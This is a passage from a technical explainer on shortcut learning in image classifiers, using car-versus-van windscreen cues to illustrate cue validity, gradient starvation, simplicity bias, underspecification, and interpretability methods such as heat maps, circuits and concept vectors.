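This reaches zero at about 45.5 degrees, so the best cut is 5.5 degrees higher than before. A vehicle at 44 degrees has a 27 per cent probability of being an automobile in the first fleet and 60 per cent in the second. Its seats, load floor and payload are the same in both fleets, so its legal class is too.

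With the new cut, the program makes about 112 mistakes in a fleet of 1,000 vehicles, compared with 159 with the old one. However, it misclassifies 76 of the 200 goods vehicles, up from 32. It makes fewer mistakes overall because it now classifies doubtful upright vehicles as automobiles, and most of them are.

A classifier trained on the first fleet does not automatically adjust to the second. If only the class frequencies differ, the developers can correct it by adding 1.39 to its log-odds. This correction fails if the vehicles within a class also differ.

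Suppose a courier firm buys vans based on hatchbacks, whose windscreens have an average slope of 34 degrees and the same standard deviation of 8. With equal numbers of vans and automobiles, the best cutoff is 33 degrees, which classifies only 55 per cent of the vehicles correctly. Each degree now changes the log-odds by 1/32, an eighth of its former effect, and adjusting for class frequencies cannot restore the lost information.

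The slopes within a class can also change over time. According to the British study of light transmittance, steeply inclined windscreens had recently become widespread, and Hu and Cicchino warn that most of the vehicles in their sample were older models. Measurements from older vehicles may therefore not describe newer ones well.

### Adding a second cue

A photograph usually contains more than one cue. Suppose that 95 per cent of automobiles have windows behind the driver, but only 20 per cent of goods vehicles do. Seeing such windows multiplies the odds of "automobile" by 95/20, or 4.75, which adds 1.56 to the log-odds. Their absence is stronger evidence for "goods vehicle", because only 5 per cent of automobiles lack them, compared with 80 per cent of goods vehicles. It multiplies the odds of "automobile" by 5/80, which subtracts 2.77 from the log-odds.

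Adding these amounts to the evidence from the slope is correct if the two cues are independent within each class. Independence here means that knowing the slope of an automobile's windscreen does not help predict whether it has rear windows, and that the same is true for goods vehicles.

In the fleet with equal numbers, the slope alone gives a vehicle at 44 degrees log-odds of −1, so the best answer is "goods vehicle". If the photograph also shows rear windows, the log-odds rise to 0.56 and the probability of "automobile" to about 64 per cent. Rear windows also change the best answer for the people carrier at 46 degrees to "automobile", but with a probability of only 51 per cent.

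A van with a windscreen at 32 degrees has exactly the average slope for an automobile, but if it has no rear windows, the log-odds of its being an automobile fall to −0.77, so it is more likely to be a goods vehicle. With enough cues, a classifier can get many conflict cases right without checking any defining condition. Training determines the weight of each cue in a network.

### Counting the same evidence twice

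Adding the cues can give the wrong answer if they are not independent. The pillars beside a windscreen lean at almost the same angle as the glass, so measuring them adds almost no information. A program that treats glass and pillars as separate cues counts the slope twice. For the vehicle at 44 degrees, it gets −2 from the slope instead of −1. Adding the 1.56 from the rear windows gives −0.44, which changes the answer from "automobile" back to "goods vehicle".

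Most related cues overlap only partly. Suppose two normally distributed cues, such as slope and perhaps roof height, separate the classes equally well, and each alone gives log-odds of 2 that some vehicle is an "automobile". Adding them gives 4, or a probability of 98 per cent. The correct total is that sum divided by 1 + r, where r is the correlation between the cues within each class, with both measured so that higher values favour the same class. With a correlation of 0.6, the total is 2.5 and the probability is 92 per cent. Both totals favour "automobile", but a user who trusted the first would expect one mistake in about 55 such vehicles, when the true rate is one in 13.

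Only correlation within a class matters. Sloping glass and rear windows will go together across a whole fleet simply because both are common on automobiles, and this does no harm. But the vans with sloping glass might mostly be based on passenger cars and keep their windows. Suppose that half of all goods vehicles at 44 degrees have rear windows, instead of the 20 per cent that holds for the whole class. At that slope, the windows multiply the odds by only 95/50, or 1.9. The probability that our vehicle is an automobile is then 41 per cent instead of 64 per cent, so "goods vehicle" becomes the better answer.

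### Cue validity

It is easy to confuse "95 per cent of automobiles have rear windows" with "95 per cent of vehicles with rear windows are automobiles". The first is the frequency of the cue within the class, and the second is its cue validity, the probability of the class given the cue. Someone who sees rear windows in a photograph and wants to know the vehicle's class needs the cue validity.

In the fleet with equal numbers, 475 of the 500 automobiles and 100 of the 500 goods vehicles have rear windows. The validity of rear windows as a cue for "automobile" is therefore 475/575, or 83 per cent. This figure changes with the mix of vehicles, even if the proportion of each class with rear windows stays the same.

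| Automobiles in the fleet | Best cut for slope alone | Validity of a slope below 40 degrees | Validity of rear windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34.5 degrees | 57% | 54% |
| 50% | 40 degrees | 84% | 83% |
| 80% | 45.5 degrees | 95% | 95% |

A cue can be rare and still have a high validity. If one automobile in 100 has a taxi sign on its roof and one goods vehicle in 10,000 does, the sign's validity as a cue for automobiles is 99 per cent in a fleet with equal numbers of each. But a program that used only this cue would miss nearly all the automobiles.

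A feature can also be common in a class without helping to identify it, even if it is a defining condition. Every vehicle in M1 has at least four wheels, so the frequency of that feature within the class is 100 per cent. Every vehicle in N1 has at least four wheels too, so in a fleet with equal numbers of each, the feature's validity is only 50 per cent, no better than a guess. A network trained only on these two classes would gain nothing by checking for four wheels, although the law requires them.

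Rosch and Mervis also weighted each attribute in their family resemblance scores by how many members of the category had it. These weights were not validities, because they did not depend on how many things outside the category had the same attribute, such as wheels.

Validity measured on a dataset can be misleading, because the people who assemble datasets often choose equal numbers of pictures for each class, as in CIFAR-10. In this example, rear windows would have a validity of 83 per cent on a balanced test set, but only 54 per cent at a depot where one vehicle in five is an automobile. Nearly half the vehicles with rear windows at that depot would be vans or lorries.

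## Why training favours features that are only correlated with the class

A photograph does not show a vehicle's payload, so a network that separates vans from cars has to rely on cues. Networks also rely on cues even when the picture plainly shows the defining condition, which is harder to explain.

### When a cue is the best evidence available

The average training loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the real frequencies. In the invented fleet with equal numbers of automobiles and goods vehicles, 88 per cent of the vehicles with a windscreen at 32 degrees are automobiles. If nothing else in the pictures helps, a network that gives each of these vehicles a 0.88 probability of being an automobile has an average loss of 0.37. A probability of 0.99 raises the loss to 0.56, because confident mistakes add so much to it, and a probability of 0.5 raises it to 0.69. Training therefore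 pushes the network towards using the windscreen's slope, with a confidence that matches the real frequency.

A cue can also deserve a lot of weight when the labels are unreliable. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so the digit's shape could predict at most 75 per cent of them. Each digit was also red or green, and the colour matched the label in 90 per cent of one batch of training pictures and 80 per cent of another. The network scored 91.1 per cent on the training pictures, but only 23.7 per cent on test pictures in which the colour matched the label 10 per cent of the time. Colour was the better predictor in the training pictures, so any procedure that only minimises the loss on them would have used it.

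### A visible definition and a stronger cue

Imagine a fleet of cars and pickups in which the only condition that matters is the open load bed, which takes a vehicle out of the American passenger class. The bed is visible in every picture of a pickup, but only as a few faint pixels behind the cab. The slope of the windscreen is far more conspicuous, but it matches the class for only 90 per cent of the vehicles. (These numbers are invented too.)

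Let the label y be +1 for automobiles and −1 for goods vehicles. For each picture, a very simple classifier receives two numbers:

- the defining feature, which is always 0.1y
- the cue, which is y for 90 per cent of the vehicles and −y for the other 10 per cent

It multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results:

score = w₁ × defining feature + w₂ × cue

A positive score means "automobile". The loss is the one described earlier, rewritten for two classes:

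loss = log(1 + exp(−y × score))

Both weights start at zero, so the classifier gives every vehicle a probability of 50 per cent. The gradient for each weight (the rate at which the loss falls as the weight rises) is then half the average of y times the feature. For the defining feature, this product is always 0.1, so the gradient is 0.05. For the cue, the product is +1 for 90 per cent of the vehicles and −1 for 10 per cent, which averages 0.8, so the gradient is 0.4.

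With a step size of 1, the weights become 0.05 for the defining feature and 0.4 for the cue. The defining feature now contributes 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.005, to the size of the score, while the cue contributes 0.4 × 1, or 0.4, which is 80 times as much. A feature's size affects both the gradient and the score, so the cue, which is ten times larger, would contribute 100 times as much if it had no exceptions.

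After this step the classifier gets every ordinary vehicle right and every exception wrong, so its accuracy is 90 per cent. If the windscreens had been hidden, the same step would have led it to classify every vehicle correctly, because even a score of 0.005 has the correct sign.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of very wide networks, that the network learns a misleading feature faster than the true one early in training if the misleading feature is common and strong enough.

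### Gradient starvation

The cue then slows the learning of the defining feature. Each picture affects the weights in proportion to the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class. Within a few dozen steps, the weight on the cue levels off at a little over 2. This is close to log 9, or 2.2, the log-odds of the class given only a cue that matches it 90 per cent of the time. The classifier now gives the correct class a probability of about 90 per cent for ordinary vehicles, so each of them has only a fifth of its original influence on the weights.

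Ordinary vehicles make up nine-tenths of the pictures, and all of them contain perfect evidence about the load bed. But the model already classifies them correctly using the cue, so they now do little to raise the weight on that evidence. The gradient for the defining feature falls from 0.05 to about 0.018. The feature's contribution to the score takes about 1,000 steps to reach 1.4, compared with about 450 if there were no cue.

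*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation after finding that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues later defined it more generally, saying that one feature starves another if strengthening the first weakens the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens when two features of unequal strength occur in the same training examples. Their proof covers classification into two classes by very wide networks, whose behaviour is approximately linear in their weights.

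They also trained a network with 500 hidden units on points from two curved, interlocking groups. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. When they shifted the points slightly, opening a narrow gap between the groups, the network learned an almost straight boundary that ignored the vertical position. Longer training, a different training algorithm and several standard methods for preventing overfitting all failed to restore the curve.

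Starvation can help when the strong feature is as reliable in use as in training, because ignoring the weaker features protects the network from learning accidental patterns. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why large networks work as well as they do on new pictures of the same kind.

### What unlimited training would do

The cue's advantage in the two-feature example is temporary. The exceptions still have large losses, and correcting them requires a larger weight on the defining feature and a smaller one on the cue. After about 1,000 steps the two features contribute equally, about 1.4 each, and from then on the classifier gets the exceptions right. By 40,000 steps the defining feature contributes about five times as much as the cue. Its contribution keeps growing while the cue's settles near 1.1, so the cue eventually becomes negligible by comparison.

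This is an instance of a general theorem, which Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. The theorem covers classifiers that add up weighted features, trained on data that such a classifier can separate perfectly. Many choices of weights separate the data, but training moves towards one of them, the max-margin classifier. The margin of a picture is y times its score, so the margin is positive if the answer is right. The max-margin classifier has the smallest weights (measured by the sum of their squares) that give every picture a margin of at least 1.

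For the cars and pickups, the requirements are

0.1w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 for ordinary vehicles

0.1w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1 for exceptions

The smallest weights that meet the requirement are w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0. Any weight on the cue would raise the margin for ordinary vehicles and lower it by the same amount for the exceptions, and the requirement applies to the picture with the smallest margin. So at the ideal end point of training, the windscreen has no effect on the classification.

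However, training approaches this end point very slowly. According to Soudry and colleagues, the remaining distance typically shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so halving the distance left after 1,000 steps takes until about step 1,000,000. The loss falls faster, roughly as 1/t, so training can look finished long before the weights have settled. *Implicit bias of any algorithm* (2020) cites later work in which much more aggressive step sizes improved the rate to 1/t, so the slowness depends partly on the training method. In practice, developers stop training when the loss or the test accuracy stops improving, and the classifier may still rely heavily on the cue at that point.

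### Memorising the exceptions

Real pictures also contain details that have nothing to do with the class, such as reflections, lamp posts and patches of sky. A network can use these details to memorise individual exceptions. For example, it might use a nearby lamp post to classify one upright passenger car as an automobile. This lowers the training loss without using the defining feature, but it doesn't help the network classify other cars.

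Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this with almost the same example in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Their defining feature always matched the label, while their cue was ten times larger and matched it 90 per cent of the time. They added 298 inputs of random noise and trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples. The classifier reached 100 per cent accuracy in training. Its accuracy was below 40 per cent on test examples in which the cue matched the label only 10 per cent of the time, even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

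As one would expect, the classifier did worse on test examples where the cue did not match the label. It got only about 30 per cent of these right, compared with about 90 per cent when the cue matched. A classifier that relied mainly on the defining feature would have scored at least 50 per cent on both groups. The final training loss was around one billionth, so training had not got stuck.

A classifier can memorise one exception with little effect on other examples by weighting each noise input in proportion to its value in that exception. When the classifier sees the exception again, the 298 products of weight and input are all positive and add up to about 298, which corrects its output. In any other example, positive and negative products mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 17 in either direction. These small disturbances add up when there are many exceptions, so the method works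 best when exceptions are rare.

Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin classifier itself relies more on the cue than on the perfect feature if there are few enough exceptions, enough noise inputs and a large enough cue. Under those conditions, even unlimited training does not fix the problem. Their classifier had 300 inputs and 1,000 training examples, so the problem can arise without more weights than examples. Neural networks trained on similar data relied on the cue too.

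In an earlier paper, *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked why the cue matters when the definition is so easy to learn. They pointed out that the max-margin classifier should ignore the cue in the plain two-feature case. They then trained one on handwritten digits with an added two-valued feature representing background colour. The digits alone were enough to separate the classes. Even so, the more closely the colour matched the label in training, the worse the classifier did on test pictures with the match reversed. They traced such failures to a geometric and a statistical skew that the cue introduces into the data, and showed that linear classifiers ignore the cue in these easy tasks if neither skew is present.

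Gradient starvation and memorisation are partly competing explanations. Puli and colleagues note that an assumption in the gradient starvation proof fails for their linear example, although the classifier still learns the shortcut. Starvation may well explain why the network is slow to learn the defining feature at first, but memorising incidental details better explains why it never relies on that feature as much as on the shortcut.

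### Simplicity bias

In the examples so far, the defining feature was faint. It can also be hard to compute. Recognising a load bed, for example, might require several layers of processing, while recognising the slope of a line requires only one. Ordinary training tends to find simple functions even when more complicated ones would fit the data as well or better, which is called simplicity bias.

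Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) used vehicles to study simplicity bias in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They joined images of handwritten digits to images of vehicles from CIFAR-10, always pairing a zero with an automobile and a one with a truck, so a network could in principle classify the pictures from either half. All four of the standard image networks they trained reached 100 per cent accuracy by relying only on the digits. Replacing the vehicle half with a random one had essentially no effect on the networks' scores, while replacing the digit scrambled them. One of the networks, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone, so the vehicles were not too hard to learn.

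Another experiment by Shah and colleagues showed that networks can rely on a simple feature even when more complicated ones predict the labels better, so the networks didn't necessarily ignore the vehicles because the digits were the better feature. The researchers measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it fully. They gave networks one simple feature that could predict 95 per cent of the labels and several complicated features that could each predict all of them. In the complicated features, the two classes alternated in seven bands along a line. The networks relied exclusively on the simple feature and scored about 95 per cent on test data. When the researchers removed it, the same kinds of network learned the complicated features and scored 100 per cent.

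These datasets are deliberately extreme, and a vehicle's windscreen and load bed are harder to separate than a digit and a photograph. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) observe that researchers had used semi-synthetic pictures because they lacked a general definition of a feature. Their paper defines one rigorously, but only for networks with a single hidden layer. Puli and colleagues also object that simplicity bias describes early training and does not explain why a network fails to learn a better feature later.

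More recent work suggests that the bias is less absolute than it seemed in 2020. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returned to the digit-and-vehicle pictures and treated a network's top-ranked components as its most important features. It found networks that use the vehicles, although ordinary training may miss such networks.

The amount of data also seems to matter. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest description of the labels, which consists of a rule plus the information needed to correct its mistakes. Correcting a cue that is right 90 per cent of the time takes about 0.47 bits per picture, so a perfect rule that takes 10,000 more bits to write down gives the shorter description after about 21,000 pictures. The theory predicts that learners will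 switch from simple shortcuts to more complicated features as the data grow, and networks followed this pattern on a partly synthetic benchmark. More data can hurt when the complicated feature is itself unreliable, because a smaller dataset would have kept the network from learning it.

The training algorithm also affects whether a network relies on a misleading cue. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure described earlier, with a newer algorithm called Muon. The networks classified pictures of handwritten digits that also contained a misleading pixel. Gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because its simplicity bias favoured the dominant feature, which was then the digit. When the pixel was bright, that bias favoured the pixel instead, and Muon did better because networks trained with it learned both features at once.

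### Predictivity and availability

A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In the worked example, the load bed is more predictive than the windscreen but less available.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured how networks weigh how easy a feature is to extract against how well it predicts the label. Their inputs were strings of 32 ones and zeros. The first half contained an easy feature, which a single layer could extract, and the second half contained a hard one, which required combining several inputs. The hard feature matched the label 90 per cent of the time, while they varied the easy feature's match from 50 to 100 per cent. At 80 per cent, the network already relied more on the easy feature, although the hard one still predicted the label better.

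In one experiment, researchers trained networks on pictures of coloured, textured shapes. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, the networks represented colour much more clearly. When shape and texture both did, the networks represented shape more clearly. This order was predictable before training, because a simple classifier could read colour most accurately, then shape, then texture, from the activations of an untrained network. Running the same check on a vehicle classifier before training may therefore indicate which cues it is likely to use.

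In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) compared networks with the statistically optimal classifier, because some use of a cue is often optimal and only the excess counts as a bias. They generated data with two features and made the less predictive one more available by multiplying its values. When the multiplier was large enough, networks relied more on that feature than on the more predictive one, and deeper networks did so more strongly. Linear classifiers showed almost no bias.

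This result appears to contradict that of Puli and colleagues, whose linear classifier relied heavily on the cue. The results probably differ because the data in this experiment contained only the two features, with no noise inputs that a classifier could use to memorise exceptions.

For networks with one hidden layer, Hermann and colleagues also derived an approximate rule for the direction of the bias. The bias favours the feature with the larger product of size and class separation, with separation measured in standard deviations. By this rule, it favours a cue that is right 85 per cent of the time over a defining feature that is right 90 per cent of the time once the cue is more than about 1.24 times as large. If the two are equally predictive, it favours the larger one.

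The effect also occurs in images. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. A ResNet-18 network relied too much on whichever shape covered more pixels, even when that shape's colour was the less reliable indicator. In another experiment, the same kind of network had to distinguish waterbirds from land birds, and the bird itself indicated the correct class in 99 per cent of images. As the researchers made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds against unusual backgrounds fell much further than it would have for an optimal classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network more accurate on these birds.

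Windscreens could be an easy cue for a network to learn, since they are large and have simple outlines, while a load bed or a row of seats may cover few pixels. However, predictivity and availability are harder to separate than their definitions imply. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured the availability of a shortcut in trained models and found that it rose as the shortcut became more predictive, and that the measure can miss a shortcut if the network learns another one first. We can't assume that a windscreen's availability is the same for every fleet.

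### Why test accuracy does not reveal the feature

Two classifiers trained on the cars and pickups could both be right for 90 per cent of the test vehicles while using different features. One relies only on the slope of the windscreen. The other relies on the load bed but misreads it in 10 per cent of the pictures, perhaps because of poor light. At a depot where the slope matches the class only half the time, the first classifier's accuracy would fall to 50 per cent, while the second's would stay at 90.

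This problem, called underspecification, is the subject of *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). The training pictures and the test score do not determine a single classifier, so the one a developer gets may depend on incidental choices such as the random starting weights. Networks seem to vary more when the features are harder. When Hermann and Lampinen trained pairs of networks to recognise shapes, the two networks' internal representations had an average correlation of 0.62. For textures, which were harder, the average was 0.41.

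Choosing the classifier with the higher test accuracy can mean choosing the one that relies more on a correlated feature. Pezeshki and colleagues trained networks to tell blond from dark hair using 162,000 photographs of celebrities. Hair colour is visible in the photographs, but gender is also a strong cue because few of the blond people are men. Blond men make up only 0.85 per cent of the training pictures. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 94.6 per cent, but only 40.4 per cent for blond men. Adding a penalty on large scores lowered average accuracy to 91.6 per cent and raised accuracy for blond men to 83.2 per cent. A developer who compared only the averages would have picked the first network, which misclassified most blond men.

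Ordinary training can do better on this task. After tuning the training settings, Puli and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 72.8 per cent, which is the accuracy on the combination of hair colour and gender that the network classified least accurately. But the result had a standard deviation of 9.4 points over only two random seeds, and other settings lowered it by more than 20 points.

These differences barely affect the average because the group is so small. If blond men are as rare in the test set as in the training set, raising their accuracy from 40 to 83 per cent adds less than 0.4 of a percentage point to the overall score, which a developer could easily mistake for noise.

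## Finding the features a trained network has learned

Test accuracy does not show which features a network uses, so finding them requires examining the network itself. Researchers have several methods for doing this. Each could lead someone checking a vehicle classifier to suspect that it relies on the windscreen, but each can also mislead.

### Heat maps

A heat map is a copy of the picture in which colours show how much each pixel contributed to a class's score. One way to compute it is layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the score and works backwards, dividing it among the units of each layer until it reaches the pixels. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) uses this method.

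Suppose a network gives a picture a score of 3 for "automobile". This score is the sum of contributions from units in the layer below, each equal to the unit's activation times a weight. A unit that responds to rear side windows contributes 2, one that responds to a slanting line below a roof contributes 1.5, and one that responds to tall flat panels contributes −0.5. Each unit's contribution becomes its relevance. The procedure then moves down a layer. If the slanting-line unit's activation came from two edge units that contributed 0.6 and 0.2, they receive three-quarters and one-quarter of its relevance, or 1.125 and 0.375.

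The general rule is

R_i = sum over j of (z_ij / Z_j) × R_j

where R_j is the relevance of unit j, z_ij is the contribution of unit i in the layer below to unit j, and Z_j is the total of all the contributions to unit j. A unit that feeds several units above it collects a share from each. The shares add up to the whole at every layer, so the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the original score of 3.

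Older methods instead calculate how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that this measures the score's sensitivity and does not explain the score the network gave.

If the map for a hatchback shows high relevance along the edges of the windscreen, the pixels there raised the automobile score. This is good reason to think the windscreen mattered, but it does not identify which of its properties did. The map would highlight roughly the same pixels whether the network responded to the slope of the glass, its size, a reflection of the sky or its position above a low bonnet.

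Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021) describe limitations of heat maps in general in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*. Highlighting someone's eye does not show whether the lids are tightened, which indicates pain, or wide open, which indicates surprise. Highlighting a building's windows does not show whether they are above one another, as in a tower, or side by side, as in a bungalow. Heat maps also can't show that something was absent. A network might favour "automobile" because a vehicle has no load bed, but there are no load-bed pixels to highlight.

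Rabold and colleagues trained networks to tell normal pictures of faces from pictures with the eyes, nose and mouth in the wrong places. Both classes contain the same parts, so a map that highlighted the parts would explain very little. The researchers used the networks' activations to locate the parts, recorded which were above, below, left or right of which, and had a program find logical rules that reproduced the networks' answers. These rules only approximate what the networks compute, although they look like written definitions. The program could also use only the four relations the researchers gave it. To find a rule about slope, they would have had to suspect that slope mattered and add it to the list.

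### Sorting heat maps into strategies

A heat map shows which parts of one picture affected its score, but the network may rely on different features in the next picture. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the wheelhouse was important for some ships and the sails or the bow for others. Averaging the maps over all the ships showed only that the centre of the picture was important. Similarly, a vehicle classifier might rely on the windscreen in front views and the load bed in side views, and an average map might show neither clearly.

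Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore used a clustering algorithm to group similar maps. They first computed a map for every picture of interest and shrank the maps to a common size. A large gap in the eigenvalues, a series of numbers that the algorithm produces, indicates how many clearly separate groups there are. A person then looks at a few maps from each group instead of thousands.

They tried this on the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs, using an older type of classifier that is not a neural network. The maps fell into four groups. In one, the relevant pixels showed a horse and rider, and in another they showed hurdles and other things that go with riding. In the other two, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones, they showed a source tag, which is a line of text in the corner of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag.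 Cutting it out greatly weakened the classifier's "horse" answer, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

A neural network trained for the same task barely reacted when the researchers removed the tag, but it had learned a different cue. The network needed square pictures, so the developers had padded the borders, and in aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue. The network used these borders as evidence for "aeroplane". The researchers missed this when they looked through heat maps for all 20 classes by hand, and found it only after clustering.

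Clustering is probably less suited to finding whether a classifier relies on the slope of the windscreen. A source tag is either there or not, but nearly every vehicle has a windscreen, so maps that highlight sloping glass might easily end up in the same group as maps that highlight upright glass, especially after the maps are shrunk. The group would still give the person checking the classifier a set of pictures in which to compare the slopes.

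### The car detector in InceptionV1

Researchers can also divide a score among units instead of pixels. Du (2018), in *Visualizing and interpreting a deep neural network for classification of vehicular orientation*, trained a network that recognised which of 36 directions a computer-generated car was facing with 98.23 per cent accuracy. Du then calculated which units in a layer contributed most to distinguishing a car facing forwards from one facing right. This identifies units worth examining, but researchers still have to find out what each one responds to.

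Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, spent thousands of hours looking for the features that networks had learned, mostly in the image network InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet). They collected the pictures that activated a unit most strongly. They also generated new pictures by adjusting the pixels to raise the unit's activation, so everything in those pictures was there because it activated the unit. When they rotated the pictures that activated a curve unit, its activation gradually faded while a unit for the next orientation became more active.

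The same test would work well for windscreens. Someone could draw a series of vehicles that differ only in windscreen slope, from 25 to 85 degrees, and plot a unit's activation against the angle. A peak at 30 degrees would show that the unit responds to slope, which a heat map cannot show. The peak would not show that the network's answer depends on that unit.

One unit in the second half of InceptionV1 responds to cars. Olah and colleagues worked out how it detects them by examining the weights on its connections. Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) report in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* that the three units with the largest weights in the layer below respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. InceptionV1 applies the same unit to many overlapping patches of a picture, with a separate weight for each position within the patch. Windows raise the car unit's activation most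 when near the top of the patch, and wheels when near the bottom. Olah and colleagues call such a group of connected units a circuit.

The car unit in this circuit computes a weighted sum of its inputs for windows above, wheels below and a body. A weighted sum need not require any particular part, so the circuit is not a definition of a car. The three-input unit described earlier required all three of its conditions because no input could exceed 1. Activations in InceptionV1 have no such limit, so a very strong response to the wheels can make up for missing windows.

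The parts also differ from the defining conditions of M1. The circuit responds to wheel-like patterns but has no known input for seats or payload. A small van has windows, bodywork and wheels in much the same places as a car, so the unit would presumably respond to vans too. Rajaram and colleagues traced the circuit using pictures of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, so their "car" includes vehicles that CIFAR-10 leaves out.

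*Zoom In* describes only the strongest connections into the car unit. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) objects that this ignores all the others, and asks how much of the unit's behaviour the simplified circuit preserves. It adds that explaining car detection by window detection leaves open how the network detects windows. For example, the unit that Olah and colleagues labelled "windows" might respond more strongly to inclined glass than to upright glass, and only further tests on that unit would show whether it does.

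Rajaram and colleagues addressed part of the objection by automating the search. For each pair of units in neighbouring layers, they multiplied the lower unit's activation by the rate at which the upper unit's activation changes with it, and averaged the result over 100 pictures. They kept the five units in each layer with the strongest links to one another. These included all four units that Olah and colleagues had found by hand, and others that also respond to cars.

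### Units that respond to unrelated things

Olah and colleagues found another InceptionV1 unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Pictures generated to activate the unit contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, so the unit is probably not detecting a subtle pattern that cat faces and car fronts share. In the layer just above the car unit, the network spreads the information about cars over several units that mostly respond to dogs, and no unit is devoted to cars.

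Olah and colleagues suggest that giving one unit several meanings lets a network store more features than it has units. One unit can represent both cars and dogs as long as they seldom appear together, because later layers can then determine which was present. However, units with several meanings make connections hard to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible links.

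A vehicle classifier could represent windscreen slope without having a single unit for it. Even if the 20 pictures that activate a unit most strongly all show sloping windscreens, the unit might also respond to something different, such as a tent, that appears further down the ranking.

### Concept vectors

Because a network can spread a property over many units, researchers also look for combinations of units. The activations of a layer are a list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. A concept vector is a direction in this space that separates pictures with some property from pictures without it. Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *ConceptExplainer*, describe the standard construction, which would go as follows for inclined windscreens:

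1. Collect some pictures of vehicles with inclined windscreens and some without.
2. Run them all through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. Its boundary is a flat surface.
4. Take the direction at right angles to this surface, pointing towards the inclined windscreens.

The next step is to find out whether moving in that direction would raise the score for a class. For a picture x, the sensitivity is

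S(x) = g(x) · v

where v is the concept vector and g(x) is the gradient, which contains the rate at which the automobile score rises with each activation in the layer. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. In a layer with only two units, if v is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient is (2, −1), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8, or 0.4. This is positive, so activations slightly more like those for inclined windscreens would give a higher automobile score.

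The concept's score for a class is the share of the class's pictures with a positive sensitivity. If 85 out of 100 automobile pictures have one, the score is 0.85. A meaningless direction would tend to score about 0.5, so Huang and colleagues trained 20 vectors per concept, each with a different random set of counterexamples, and tested whether the scores differed significantly from 0.5. Rabold and colleagues warn that repeated runs for the same concept produce different vectors, so they average several to get a more stable one.

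This score depends on how many sensitivities are positive, regardless of their size. An inclined windscreen that raised the automobile score only slightly in every picture would still get the maximum of 1.

*ConceptExplainer* finds concepts automatically by cutting each class's pictures into segments, grouping segments with similar activations and scoring each group. Huang and colleagues demonstrate it on seven vehicle classes, including cabs, jeeps and school buses, using the GoogLeNet layer that contains the car unit. Of the concepts the classes shared, windows ranked highest, followed by the sides of cars. Wheels also had some influence, as did urban backgrounds, except for jeeps, which are mostly photographed in deserts and woods.

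This is the closest published result to the windscreen example, and it fits the circuit in *Zoom In*, but it is weak evidence about slope. Window segments can come from any side of a vehicle and at any angle. A concept that all seven classes share may also mainly help the network tell vehicles from animals, rather than one vehicle from another. Huang and colleagues present the case as a walk-through by an imaginary user, so it is a demonstration and not a controlled experiment. In their study with real users, one participant asked why the network correctly classified pictures of cabs when every concept had a negative influence, and the tool could not answer.

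A person also has to name the concepts that these methods extract. Serre Lab's *Tow truck (864)*, a web page on the features behind one ImageNet class, shows four important concepts as unnamed sets of picture fragments. The viewer has to decide whether a set represents the crane, the cab or the glass.

### Correlated concepts

Suppose that nearly all the pictures with inclined windscreens show cars, while the pictures without them show lorries. The linear classifier can then separate the two sets by roof height or rear windows just as well as by windscreen angle. The resulting vector would be labelled "inclined windscreen" but would largely represent "car", so it would get a high score for cars. To avoid this, both sets need the same mix of classes, including vans with inclined windscreens and cars with upright ones, which are usually the hardest pictures to find.

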